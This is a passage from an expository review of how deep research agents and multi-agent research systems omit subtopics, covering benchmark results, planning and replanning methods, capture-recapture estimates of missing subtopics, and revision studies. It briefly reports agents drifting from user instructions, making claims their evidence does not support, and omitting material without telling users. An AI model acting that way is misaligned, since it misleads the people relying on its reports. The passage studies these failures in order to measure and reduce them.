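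Yu and colleagues examined research reports from two frameworks on 100 tasks each. Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, drifted from the user's instructions in 51 reports. Step Deep Research, running on Step-3.5-Flash, made claims its evidence didn't support in 80 reports. The judge found no error in 44 of Open Deep Research's reports and 13 of Step Deep Research's. Some cases of drift may involve a neglected request, but the figures don't separate these from other kinds of drift.

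### Whether splitting causes the gaps

Agents leave things out even when they don't divide the work. All twelve agents in *LIFESEARCH* ran in the same tool-using loop, and the paper describes no split among workers, yet incomplete answers were a recurring failure. Researchers would have to compare the same model with and without a split to find out whether splitting makes omissions more or less common.

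Two of the benchmarks allow rough comparisons of this kind.

| Benchmark and measure | Model | One agent | System that divides the work | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LiveResearchBench*, coverage | GPT-5 | 83.4% | 61.6% (Deerflow+) | −21.8 points |
| *LiveResearchBench*, coverage | GPT-5 | 83.4% | 65.3% (Open Deep Research) | −18.1 points |
| *LiveResearchBench*, coverage | Grok-4 | 86.3% | 89.3% (Grok-4 Heavy) | +3.0 points |
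| *DRBench Pro*, breadth | Qwen3.8 Max | 31.1% | 46.6% (three or four workers) | +15.5 points |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence that a team of agents can cover less than its model does alone, but splitting the work may not be the cause. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower coverage to memory, because adding workers can push the number of retrieved pages into the thousands and the system loses important evidence when it compresses them to fit its context. The final writing step also limited the length of these two systems' reports, while GPT-5 alone could write up to 128,000 tokens. The study didn't test these explanations separately.

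GPT-5 also drafted the checklists and was one of the two judges. Any bias toward its own style would matter less here than in a comparison between different companies' models, because all three systems run on GPT-5.

Grok-4 Heavy's small advantage is even harder to interpret, because xAI hasn't disclosed how the system works. Wang and colleagues conclude that multi-agent systems provide reliable gains, but their conclusion rests on an average of several measures. On coverage alone, the four multi-agent systems averaged about 72%, compared with 78% for five single-agent deep research systems and 61% for eight single agents with ordinary web search. The multi-agent group's overall advantage came mainly from presentation and attaching citations to claims.

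The Qwen comparison in *DRBench Pro* suggests the opposite. In the paper's framework, the model divides every query into exactly three non-overlapping scopes. Three workers research them in parallel, each with at most three searches and twelve page openings. The system then checks once for a gap and may create a fourth worker before it writes the report. With this framework, Qwen3.8 Max scored 15.5 points higher on breadth and 6.3 points higher on depth than it did with its provider's own web search. The reports were also about a quarter shorter, so the gains didn't come from writing more.

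However, workers in the framework could search only English Wikipedia, which is also the source of the reference lists. An agent that searches the open web may find equally good material that matches no item on those lists. The framework also spent more on model calls, about $0.44 per report compared with $0.09 with the provider's search. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from dividing the work, the choice of source or the extra spending.

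Huang and colleagues also ran Open Deep Research, the system in the table's second row, on 24 of their queries. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as its model, it reached 57.1% overall coverage. The same model scored 45.4% in the three-worker framework, and only Claude Opus 5 did better than Open Deep Research on those queries, with 58.7%. Open Deep Research came close to the top here, although it fell well behind a single agent on the other benchmark. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different models and definitions of coverage. But they suggest that you can't predict how complete a system's reports will be just from knowing that it has several agents.

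Open Deep Research made about 134 searches per query, while the three-worker framework made about ten. Open Deep Research's reports were also five times as long. This extra work may explain much of the difference between the two systems, and extra work may also explain much of the 90.2% advantage in Anthropic's internal test. Anthropic's result is good evidence that a parallel design can be worth using when a developer is willing to pay for the extra tokens, but it doesn't show what a single agent would achieve with the same resources.

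None of these comparisons gives both designs an equal budget. A fair test would use the same model, sources, number of searches, token limit and report length, and would vary only whether one agent or several did the research. Report length should be controlled because it can change coverage by several percentage points. When Huang and colleagues set a target of 1,200 words on 24 queries, Qwen3.8 Max shortened its reports by nearly half and its overall coverage fell from 49.1% to 43.3%. Gemma 4 31B wrote longer reports, and its coverage rose from 32.1% to 34.0%.

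### Where the material disappears

None of these studies records both how well each worker covered its scope and how much of the subject the whole report covered in the same runs. Abrams's national-parks run has both figures, but it is a single run. Researchers would need both figures from many runs to calculate how much of the missing material lay outside every worker's scope.

*DRBench Pro* comes closest to measuring how subtopics go missing. It tested seven models on 24 queries in the three-worker framework, measuring coverage first in the material the agents retrieved and then in the finished report. Of the items that the retrieved material fully covered, 47% were no longer fully covered in the report. Qwen3.8 Max kept 65.6% of these initially covered items, while Qwen3.7 Plus kept only 36.4%. All seven models kept a larger share of the items at the top of the tree than of those at the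 bottom, which is reasonable when condensing.

The breadth scores better show how much this matters for missing subtopics, because they give more weight to items near the top. Depending on the model, the retrieved material already lacked 45 to 57 points of breadth, and writing the report removed another 5 to 19. These are net figures, since a model can also add items from memory, but for every model most of the shortfall arose before the writing began.

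The shortfall at retrieval still has two possible causes. The lead agent may have left a branch out of all three scopes, or a worker may have had the branch in its scope and not found the material, which is quite possible with three searches. The researchers have complete records of 1,008 runs in this framework. They could measure the first cause directly by comparing the ten branches of each query with the workers' briefs and counting the branches that no brief included.

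Adding a worker doesn't seem to be enough to ensure good coverage. The gap check led to a fourth worker in 52% of runs with Qwen3.7 Plus and 98% with MiniMax M3, but how often a model added one was only weakly associated with its coverage. Huang and colleagues infer that good planning matters more than the number of workers. However, this evidence compares different models, and the weaker ones may have had more gaps to fill. It doesn't show what the same model would have scored without the fourth worker.

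### What a reference list can miss

Any reference list can itself lack a subtopic, including the sub-questions that GPT-4 wrote for Xie and colleagues. If a list were based on the lead agent's narrow reading of the topic, it would contain only the visual arts, and the hypothetical creative-industries report would score 90% instead of 27%.

Using Wikipedia makes the list less dependent on one model's memory, but a subtopic can enter a DRBench Pro tree only if an article links to it and Claude Opus 4.8 selects it. To see how much the choice of model matters, Huang and colleagues had Kimi K2.6 rebuild the trees, queries and items for ten cases, then tested four systems on both versions.

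| System | Claude-built version | Kimi-built version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.8% | 40.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 51.3% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.7% | 34.2% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 44.1% | 25.8% |

The ranking stayed the same, but every score fell by 12 to 18 points, and Claude's lead over Grok shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. With only ten cases, the smaller lead could be due to chance, or Claude Opus 5 could have benefited earlier from a list made by another Claude model. The general fall is harder to explain in these ways, though some of it may come from harder queries, since Kimi rewrote those too. Still, a coverage score of 57% evidently measures a system's performance against one particular list, not the share of a subject that its reports contain.

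Human review reduces the models' influence but doesn't remove it. In *LiveResearchBench*, experts settled the scope of each task partly by considering clarifying questions from o3 Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research, two of the systems the benchmark then tested. The experts could easily reject a poor suggestion, but they had to think of any subtopic that neither system's questions covered.

A reference list can also include items that a good report could reasonably leave out. One item in the roguelike tree requires the report to explain that games used predefined seed values to generate large worlds, though Huang and colleagues call this an optional extension of the discussion. Their query about the temperance movement asks for an explanation "without simply listing every organization or figure involved", but the judge checks the report for hundreds of relations between named subjects,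 so a writer who followed the instruction well could lose marks.

On that temperance query, o3 Deep Research and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39.4% and 41.8% overall but emphasised different branches. Both selections may be defensible, so these scores are not evidence that each report lacked more than half of what the user needed. Questions that call for an exhaustive list leave less room for such choices. WideSearch, which Wang and colleagues describe as a test of broad information collection through tables, is built around such questions. Its format is better suited to establishing that an entry is missing, but a system that fills a table well may still divide an open-ended subject into subtopics badly.

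Coverage scores don't distinguish disclosed gaps from undisclosed ones, so a report gains nothing in DRBench Pro by stating that it excluded a branch. LIFESEARCH comes closer to testing disclosure because some of its tasks require the agent to acknowledge missing evidence or state the limits of its answer. But its overall score combines those requirements with all the others, so it doesn't show how often an agent left something out without telling the user.

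## Ways of finding and closing gaps

Most remedies target the plan, because the scopes it assigns to workers limit coverage before any of them runs a search. Developers disagree about whether the lead agent should read anything before it writes the plan. If it plans from memory, it leaves out whatever the model doesn't recall, but if it searches first, the plan may follow whatever the search returns.

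### Planning before or after the first search

*Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes STORM, an early system that gathers information before planning an article. A model lists topics related to the assigned topic, and the system fetches the tables of contents of their Wikipedia articles. From these, the model derives five perspectives, and the researchers add a sixth for basic facts. For the opening ceremony of the 2022 Winter Olympics, one perspective might be an event planner's, with questions about transport and budgets. The system then simulates an interview from each perspective, asking up to five questions and drawing the answers from web searches. Finally, the model drafts an outline from its internal knowledge and revises it using the interviews.

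The researchers compared STORM's outlines with the headings of 100 recent Wikipedia articles. The table gives the share of the human-written headings that each outline matched, with partial credit for headings with similar meanings.

| How the model made the outline | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 80.2% | 87.7% |
| After a search on the topic | 73.6% | 89.6% |
| Full STORM | 86.3% | 92.7% |
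| STORM without the perspectives | 84.5% | 92.4% |
| STORM without the interviews | 78.0% | 88.8% |

The survey of related articles supplies the perspectives, and it added only 1.8 points for GPT-3.5 and 0.3 for GPT-4. The interviews added 8.3 and 4.0 points, but they require up to 30 questions, each with its own searches. The survey helped somewhat more with the people, places and organisations named in headings, raising GPT-4's score from 42.7% to 45.9%. It can also miss subtopics because the model chooses the related topics from memory. A model that associates creative AI with image generators might fetch the contents of articles on digital art and photography but not one on music.

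The table also partly supports developers who distrust early searching. Searching the topic first made GPT-3.5's outlines worse than those it wrote from memory, but made GPT-4's slightly better. Both models are now several generations old, and search results may be less likely to harm a newer model's outlines.

*Don't Stop Early*, a paper from Salesforce, describes a system that, unlike STORM, outlines the whole report without a search tool. The paper argues that early results can draw the plan towards tangential details that are easy to find. A model expands each part of the request into specific questions, then reviews the outline for missing or vague ones. A planner turns the questions into research steps and decides which can run in parallel. After each set of steps, the system compares the findings with the outline and can add or change steps. It does this a fixed number of times, then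 freezes the plan.

The researchers tested the Salesforce system on reports that prepare sales staff for meetings with ten customer accounts. They scored each report's answers to 124 checklist questions from 1 (no answer) to 5 (fully covered). Using only public web search, the system averaged 3.99. OpenAI's deep research system scored 3.53, Gemini's 3.51, DeerFlow 3.30 and Open Deep Research 3.18. DeerFlow and Open Deep Research ran on GPT-4.1, as did the Salesforce system, so a better model doesn't explain its lead over them. With GPT-5.1 the Salesforce system scored only 3.70, partly because it sometimes added material that the report didn't require.

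The outline's contribution to the lead is harder to determine. In a version that could also search the company's internal records, the full system scored 4.31. It scored 4.02 without the workers' stopping conditions, 3.94 without the outline review and 3.80 without the outline. The researchers report that removing the stopping conditions caused the largest loss, which makes sense only if they removed the parts cumulatively. In that case, the outline and its review contributed 0.22 points between them, and the stopping conditions contributed 0.29. Together, the three parts raised tool calls per report from 255 to 417 and running time from 40 to 47 minutes.

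The sales task also made planning easier than an open question would. Every report followed a template with sections such as the customer's background, organisational structure and competitors, so the template supplied the main subtopics. The checklist was also biased, since 83 of its 173 candidate questions came from reports by three competing systems, OpenAI's, Gemini's and DeerFlow. Sales staff then removed some questions and suggested others. If anything, the bias favoured the competing systems, but a subtopic that all three missed could enter the list only if a person thought of it.

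On DeepResearch Bench, a public benchmark without a template, the system scored 54.9 for comprehensiveness with GPT-5.1, while GPT-5.1 with only a search tool scored 50.7. The approach therefore seems to help with more open questions too, though less than the sales results might suggest.

The later comparisons all use the outline as the standard, so they can't reveal a subtopic missing from it. Only the review before the research could catch the omission, and no outside source is available for that review.

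STORM surveys how other writers have divided neighbouring subjects, whereas Salesforce objects to evidence that happens to be easy to find. A lead agent could reconcile the two approaches by looking up how people usually divide the field, fixing the outline and only then searching for evidence. Neither study tested that sequence.

### Replanning from results

A system can also leave some tasks undivided until it has some results. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a planner builds a tree of tasks and divides a task further only when the results it depends on have arrived. A separate agent manages the workers on each task at the bottom of the tree. If the research fails or turns up no plausible answer, the planner keeps the supported findings but discards the tree and builds a new one.

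One test question involved a 1993 supplement to a role-playing game, one of whose authors had written a children's book in 2015. A planner that could add tasks as results came in first had workers identify the supplement, which had four authors, and then created a task to check which of them had written the book. A version that planned everything in advance had to search separately for children's authors with role-playing credits and then compare that list with the supplement's authors. Both versions found the answer, but the first needed four tasks and the second needed five.

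On 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, the full system answered 92.0% correctly. Planning everything in advance lowered this to 90.5%, and preventing the planner from rebuilding its tree lowered it to 89.5%. These are differences of only three and five questions, so chance could explain much of them. The planner rebuilt the tree on 35 questions, and the system answered 27 of them correctly. It would probably have answered most of those 27 correctly anyway, since accuracy fell so little without rebuilding. Waiting for results didn't slow the full system, which took a median of 25 minutes, compared with 30 for the version that planned everything in advance.

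For a research report, the main weakness is the trigger for replanning. A BrowseComp question has one answer, so the planner can tell when it hasn't found it, but it has no similar way to tell that its answer to an open question is incomplete. The planner does check that each division covers its parent task, but it relies on its own idea of what the task includes. The tested settings also allowed at most four subtasks per task, so a planner with ten subtopics would have to group them.

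### Checking the plan against an outside list

Textbook chapters, review articles and official classifications already divide many subjects into parts. After drafting its plan, a lead agent could find such a list and match each entry to a worker's scope. For each entry without a match, it would extend a scope, create a worker or record why it left the entry out. This applies the list-then-verify method from the clinical notes to the plan, with a published list in place of a transcript.

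In the worked example, the CREAATIF briefing's description of the creative industries names five of the seven subtopics that the narrow plan leaves out. Adding all five would raise the upper limit on coverage from 30% to 80%. To find them, the lead agent would only need to run a search or two and compare two short lists, although the additional workers would use far more computation than this check.

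The evidence for this remedy is indirect. In the 2024 study by Xie and colleagues, answers improved more when the system was given the core sub-questions than when it was asked to write its own, which suggests that a good list helps. However, GPT-4 wrote those sub-questions from memory. STORM did use outside lists, but its small gains came from the tables of contents of related articles, which may fit a topic less well than the table of contents of a textbook on that topic.

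An outside list also has gaps. It may predate some lines of work, which is likely with AI, and its compilers chose entries to suit their own purpose. For example, a classification for economic statistics divides the creative industries by type of business. Checking the plan against it would remind the lead agent to cover music, but perhaps not copyright or freelancers' pay, which concern every type of business. Comparing the plan with two lists made for different purposes would catch more gaps, but the lead agent would have more entries to consider and reject.

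### A worker with no assigned scope

Another possibility is to give one worker the question and the plan, and ask it to search for relevant material that the plan leaves out. For example, it could search for AI in the creative industries, excluding images and photography, and would soon come across music. This worker only has to recognise a missing subtopic in its search results, whereas a reviewer without tools has to recall it.

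*Improving Completeness in Deep Research Agents through Targeted Enrichment* (Wonnink, 2026) tests HERO, a system that chooses a varied set of search queries, looks for gaps in the results, and runs follow-up searches. Wonnink reports that HERO had the highest coverage among the systems compared, with a key-point recall of 67.6 on the benchmark DeepResearchGym, and finds that both the varied queries and the gap-filling contributed. But HERO fills gaps within the research on each sub-query, so at least some of this work deepens subtopics that the system has already chosen.

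HERO selects its queries with a facility-location objective. In the standard form, V is a pool of candidate queries, S is the set selected from it, and sim(i, j) is the similarity between queries i and j:

f(S) = Σᵢ∈V maxⱼ∈S sim(i, j)

Each candidate contributes its similarity to the closest selected query, so a high total means that every candidate has a near neighbour in S. Adding a second query about photography raises the total only a little if S already contains one, while adding a query about graphic design raises it more. This formally guarantees variety, but only relative to the pool. If a model writes 30 candidates, all about the visual arts, the best selection will cover the visual arts evenly but contain nothing about music.

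A worker without an assigned scope costs about as much to run as any other, and it can repeat what the others find. It may also bring back borderline subjects that the lead agent then has to accept or reject. Its instructions can also narrow its search. For example, a worker told to find gaps in a report on AI art will probably return with another art form, such as sculpture.

### Estimating how many subtopics are missing

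A list of subtopics is only a few lines of text, so a developer can have several agents divide the same question without seeing one another's lists, then merge the lists to include subtopics that a single agent missed. If one agent names 12 subtopics, another names 10, and 8 appear on both lists, the merged list has 12 + 10 − 8 = 14.

The overlap can also give an estimate of how many subtopics neither agent named. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) gives the example of a biologist who marks seven fish and releases them. If 40% of a later catch have marks, the seven were probably about 40% of the population, so there are roughly 17 fish in all.

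For subtopics, let n₁ and n₂ be the lengths of the two lists, m the number of subtopics on both, and N the unknown total. If the second list is a fair sample of all the subtopics, the share of it that also appears on the first list should be close to the share of all subtopics that the first list contains:

m / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N, so N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If two lists contain 12 and 10 subtopics and have 8 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The agents have found 14, so about one subtopic is missing. Another split may be worthwhile, though the estimate doesn't identify the missing subtopic.

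With more than two lists, a developer can use a formula by the statistician Anne Chao. If f₁ is the number of subtopics that appear on exactly one list and f₂ the number on exactly two, about f₁² / (2f₂) subtopics are missing from every list. Suppose five lists contain 14 distinct subtopics, of which four appear on one list and four on two. The formula then estimates 4² / (2 × 4) = 2 missing subtopics, for a total of 16.

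Researchers have used such estimates for several kinds of lists. *Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs* (2019) applies them to Wikidata, a database that volunteers edit, and describes earlier work in which people listed items such as ice cream flavours. The researchers in that earlier work also estimated whether more answers would be worth paying for. A developer could use the same method to decide whether to make further splits. *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026) applies the estimators to the brands and websites that language models name when someone repeats a question. It does not claim to list everything the models could produce.

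The method fails if both agents overlook the same subtopics. Suppose there are 20 subtopics, but both agents draw their lists, of 12 and 10, at random from the same 15. The lists will still share about 8, because 12 × 10 / 15 = 8. The estimate will be 15, because the other five subtopics don't affect any number in the formula.

The agents don't have to be completely unaware of a subtopic for this to happen. Let pᵢ be the chance that an agent names subtopic i, and suppose the agents work independently with the same chances. The average list length is then Σpᵢ, the average overlap is Σpᵢ², and the estimate will be close to:

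(Σpᵢ)² / Σpᵢ²

This equals the true number only if every subtopic is equally likely to appear, and otherwise it is smaller. The table shows four invented cases, using average values.

| Case | Subtopics that exist | Found | Estimated total | Estimated missing | Actually missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lists are fair samples | 15 | 14 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Both agents draw on the same 15 | 20 | 14 | 15 | 1 | 6 |
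| Ten subtopics have a 90% chance of appearing, ten have a 10% chance | 20 | 11.8 | 12.2 | 0.4 | 8.2 |
| Two shared subtopics have different names on each list | 15 | 16, counting two twice | 20 | 4 | 1 |

The third case is probably closest to how models behave, and the error is severe. The agents have found fewer than 12 of 20 subtopics, but the estimate suggests that they have nearly finished. In the last case, the estimate suggests that there is more left to find than there is, because the software mistakenly counts "computer games" and "interactive entertainment" as separate subtopics.

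When the lists are short, a single doubtful match can also change the estimate noticeably. With an overlap of 7 instead of 8, it rises from 15 to about 17. A small overlap is therefore a reason to check the names and then look for more subtopics, and a large one is weak evidence that the merged list is complete. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies Chao's method to repeated samples from models, states the same limit. Its estimates cover only what its sampling process could find but hasn't yet drawn.

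### Whether different models leave out the same things

Using a different model for each split should make the lists more independent, but several studies suggest that models have a lot in common. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They compared the answers using embeddings, which represent meaning as numbers. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 71% to 82%. They warn that combining models may not give real diversity if the models' training overlaps.

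*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures exaggerate the effect. Any two answers to the same request will share a topic and a format, which makes their embeddings similar even if the ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, the threshold for convergence in the original study. But pairs in that study exceeded the threshold two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither study compared the models with people who had answered the same requests.

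The reanalysis also shows how unevenly models choose among possible answers. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared it to a river. Many of the other comparisons appeared only a few times. Capture-recapture produces its largest underestimates when answers are distributed this way. However, 132 responses offered several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in those responses. Asking for a long list may therefore bring out subtopics that a model would omit if it had to pick a few.

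Multiple-choice tests provide clearer evidence, because each wrong answer is easy to identify. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs of models that had both answered a question wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, so the two best models may still make many of the same mistakes.

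*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even closer agreement. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

The difference between those last two results matters for merging lists of subtopics. A correct minority loses the vote on a multiple-choice test because only one answer is allowed, but a plan can include a subtopic that only one of 15 models named. A lead agent should therefore collect every suggestion and then judge each one, because keeping only the subtopics most models agreed on would discard the additions that make repeated splits useful.

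None of these studies measured omissions directly, and choosing the same wrong answer is a different failure from forgetting the same subtopic. People who share an education would presumably also make some of the same mistakes. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat agreement between models as proof that a plan is complete. Lists of subtopics drawn from different sources, such as one from a model's memory and another from a textbook's table of contents, should share fewer omissions than lists that two models write from memory.

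### Repairing a gap once someone has found it

A system that learns about a missing subtopic still has to add it without damaging the rest of the report. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five deep research agents. A judge compared each agent's first report with an expert-written checklist. A simulated user then asked for one missing item, and the agent revised the report.

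The agents added the requested item at least 90% of the time, but they also removed or covered less fully between 24% and 39% of the items in their first reports. Coverage fell in 13 of the 15 combinations of agent and question set. Requests to change only the format also caused this damage. Averaged over all three kinds of feedback, each agent damaged between 16% and 28% of the items it had covered. Citations generally became less reliable as well.

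Further requests could also undo earlier repairs. After the first request, Perplexity's agent satisfied 90% of what the user had asked for. By its fourth report, it satisfied only 66% of all the requests made up to then, although the earlier requests were still in its context.

The researchers also tried giving the revision to a separate model that was good at following instructions. For OpenAI's agent, this reduced the damaged share from about 30% to 11%, and coverage rose by 5.1 points instead of falling by 3.7. However, the share of cited claims that their sources supported fell by 30 points, compared with 22 without the separate model. Naming several missing items at once worked better than naming one, so a reviewer should collect the gaps it finds and send them together.

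*Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested less specific help with three models in Open Deep Research, which divides its work among parallel workers. The test used 50 tasks with expert checklists. In one condition, the system only reflected on its report and revised it. In the other, a model that had seen the checklist results described two or three weaknesses in the research, such as a neglected area or a poor choice of sources. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

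| Model | First report | After reflection alone | After one round of guidance | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | 40.2 | 53.1 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 | 65.4 | 69.4 |

Reflection led all three models to do more research, but it hardly changed their scores. After reflecting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash satisfied 199 new criteria but no longer satisfied 198 that it had met before. With guidance, scores rose by 8 to 15 points, most in breadth and depth of analysis. The agents could evidently find much of the missing material once they knew where to look, so their main difficulty was noticing what was missing. The guidance came from a checklist that a working system wouldn't have, so the gains indicate how much a very good gap detector might improve scores.

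GPT-4.1 did worse after the second round of guidance because its revised report no longer met 24% of the criteria it had already satisfied. Open Deep Research repeats the whole job for every revision, and GPT-4.1 kept only 27% of its citations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept 54% and lost 9% of its satisfied criteria, but it used far more tokens. Guidance also can't help when the model can't get the evidence. On a task about the cash flow of the exchange operator CME Group, GPT-4.1 was told to use quarterly filings, couldn't find one of the figures and produced a worse report.

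The results suggest researching the missing subtopic separately and adding it as a new section, without changing the existing text. Ordinary software could confirm that the other sections hadn't changed. This approach would preserve the report's existing coverage, but it could leave the new section poorly connected to the others. If the music section is added last, for example, the film section won't mention that AI-generated soundtracks affect composers.

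### Stating the scope

A system can tell readers about gaps it doesn't close. A useful scope statement contains specific entries that readers can act on, as in this invented example.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| How the system interpreted the question | "Creative industries" means the visual arts |
| Subtopics it researched | Digital art, graphic design, photography |
| Subtopics it left out, and why | Music and film, because the budget allowed three workers |
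| Searches that stopped early or found nothing | Photographers' fees: one search, first page of results only |
| Where the list of subtopics came from | The model's memory, with no outside list |

The coverage statement adds a few lines of text and takes little extra computing if the system keeps its briefs and search records. Software should copy the researched subtopics from the briefs. If a lead agent writes the statement from its own understanding instead, it may report that the creative industries were covered when the briefs included only some of them.

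HTN-Orchestrate produces part of such a statement. It marks each task as resolved or open, and if it runs out of budget, it reports the requirements it hasn't met. Deng and colleagues scored only its answers, so their results don't show how accurate or useful those reports are.

Listing the researched subtopics may help readers notice a gap even if the system hasn't detected it. A musician who reads "digital art, graphic design, photography" will see that music is missing, but a reader new to the field may not, and such readers are the most likely to need the report. By the definition used here, the gap also remains silent until the statement names music.

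A list of excluded subtopics can include only those someone thought of. If it contains only music and film, a reader may assume that the report covers everything else, including computer games and architecture. Recording where the report's list of subtopics came from reduces this risk, because a reader who learns that the model wrote that list from memory has a reason to look for another.
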